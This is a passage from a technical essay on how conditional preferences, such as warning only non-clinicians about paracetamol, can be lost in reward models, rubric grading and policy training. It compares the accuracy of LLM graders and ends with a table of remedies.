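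Reference answers clearly helped, but they could also depend on a condition they don't state. If the reference answer includes a warning, the rubric will probably require that warning even when a clinician asked the question. HealthBench rewards answers that suit the reader's expertise, but the paper doesn't report how often the trained models' answers did so. The gains are therefore only indirect evidence that rubrics preserve conditions.

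Other work supports rubrics. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives a checklist from each instruction and uses the weighted score as the reward. This consistently improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the other automatic feedback sources gave mixed results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on a mixture of rubrics and automatically checkable answers beat training on either alone.

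A grader can't apply a condition that the rubric leaves out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) finds that models are limited more by how well they choose which criteria to keep than by how well they generate suitable ones. A model might therefore generate the criterion "leaves out advice that a clinician already knows" and then drop it for a more obvious one, such as accuracy.

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt is a lot of work. *PReMISE* (2026) instead develops reusable rubrics from preference data, then checks how a grader applies them and edits those that cause errors. A reusable criterion has to include its condition, for example "if the user is not a health professional, the answer warns about other medicines". *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' comments and has the model that writes them state when each applies and, where useful, when it doesn't. If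 the wrong criterion is selected for a case, the model narrows that criterion and strengthens the one that should have applied.

### Graders that misapply conditions

When a criterion is conditional, the grader must decide whether the condition holds. Suppose the clinician's rubric contains the correct dose (1.0), the conditional warning above (0.7) and brevity (0.3). The user is a health professional, so the warning is not required and both answers should get credit for that criterion. N then earns 1, and W earns 0.85 because it misses the brevity credit. But if the grader treats the warning as a requirement, N earns only 0.65, less than W. If the grader makes this mistake more than 43% of the time when grading N, W has the higher average reward, and training teaches the assistant to warn clinicians.

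In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models as graders against human labels on 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding sessions. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on coding sessions, at 89.4% (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria), but it often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

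It is less clear that conditions are harder to grade than other criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, report results by type of criterion:

| Grader | Accuracy on conditional criteria | Accuracy on all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| o3-mini | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 71.2% |

The conditional criteria were about as hard to grade as the rest. These figures probably understate the graders' usual accuracy, because the researchers kept only cases where four models had disagreed on a first pass. Language models supplied the reference labels, which matched human judgements in 85% of 160 checked cases.

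Checking one criterion at a time helps graders judge more accurately. GPT-4.1 was 82.2% accurate when it considered each criterion separately and explained its reasoning, but 70.4% accurate when it went through the whole list at once. Peng and colleagues also found that every grader they tested on long coding sessions did worse with four or five criteria in a single request. For research reports, grouping the criteria made little difference.

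The extra accuracy requires many more checks during training. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses for each prompt, so checking each criterion in a ten-item rubric separately would take 160 checks per prompt instead of 16. Their best variant avoids the extra checks by asking for one overall score per response, but that score doesn't show whether the grader misread a condition.

Repeating a check and taking the majority answer also helps a little, and most of the gain comes from the first three to five votes. Repetition can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, such as always requiring the warning. A second model may be more useful for catching such mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding sessions.

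Developers can often avoid the problem by deciding whether the condition applies when they write the rubric for a prompt. If the prompt says that the user is a pharmacist, the rubric can leave out the warning, so the grader doesn't have to interpret an "if". A person can also read the rubric before training starts, which is much easier than checking thousands of grades afterwards.

### Wrong guesses and behaviour that is too narrow

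Any method that infers who is asking will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier paracetamol example, giving each user the right answer had an average utility of 4.6, compared with 4 for giving everyone W. If the assistant misjudges a share e of each group, the average utility is

4.6(1 − e)

The inference is therefore worth using only if it is wrong less than about 13% of the time. An assistant that is wrong more often should ask, hedge or warn everyone.

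Training can also make a behaviour too narrow, so that it doesn't appear where people want it. With C3PO, this could happen if GPT-4 writes a near-scope prompt that actually meets the condition. For the Python instruction, "Show me how a decorator works" might be such a prompt. Fine-tuning on the original answer would then teach the model to add explanations to code that should stand alone.

Protecting the old behaviour too strongly can also make a model follow feedback less where the condition applies. C3PO fine-tunes on one of the original model's answers to each prompt outside the condition. When Stephan and colleagues instead made the new model match the original's full probability distribution at every token of those answers, adherence to the feedback dropped substantially on prompts that met the condition. They suggest that some small changes outside the condition may be useful.

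Developers need in-scope prompts from categories they left out of training to test whether a behaviour has become too narrow. If the clinicians in the training data were all pharmacists and ward doctors, the test should include midwives, dentists and paramedics. When developers can't eliminate both kinds of error, they should accept the less harmful one. For example, it is safer to leave out the paracetamol warning in too few cases than in too many.

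### Choosing a remedy

A context-aware reward model works best for an assistant that serves many kinds of user and usually knows something about them, because one reward model can apply many conditions. C3PO is better suited to a single written instruction when a language model can write examples that show where the instruction applies. Rubrics work well when requirements vary from prompt to prompt and mistakes are serious enough to justify the grading. Developers can combine these methods if a condition is lost at more than one stage.

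| Where the condition is lost | Remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The labels don't record the context | Store the context with each comparison, or generate contexts that reverse the preference | More labelling, and synthetic contexts may not match real users |
| The context is missing from the prompt but may be clear from the user's history | Infer it from past choices, or ask the user | Wrong guesses, or a delay for the user |
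| The reward model ignores a stated condition | Train on the same two responses with opposite labels; prompt-free prioritisation or AttnRM may also help | New comparisons for each kind of condition |
| The reward model applies a preference where people have none | Try tie training outside the condition only | Little evidence so far for this use |
| The rubric leaves out the condition, or the grader misreads it | Settle the condition in a rubric for each prompt, and check criteria separately | Many more calls to the grader |
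| Policy training spreads the behaviour | Use C3PO's near-scope and out-of-scope examples, or persona-preserving regularization if the default prompt lies outside the condition | Weaker or overly narrow behaviour |
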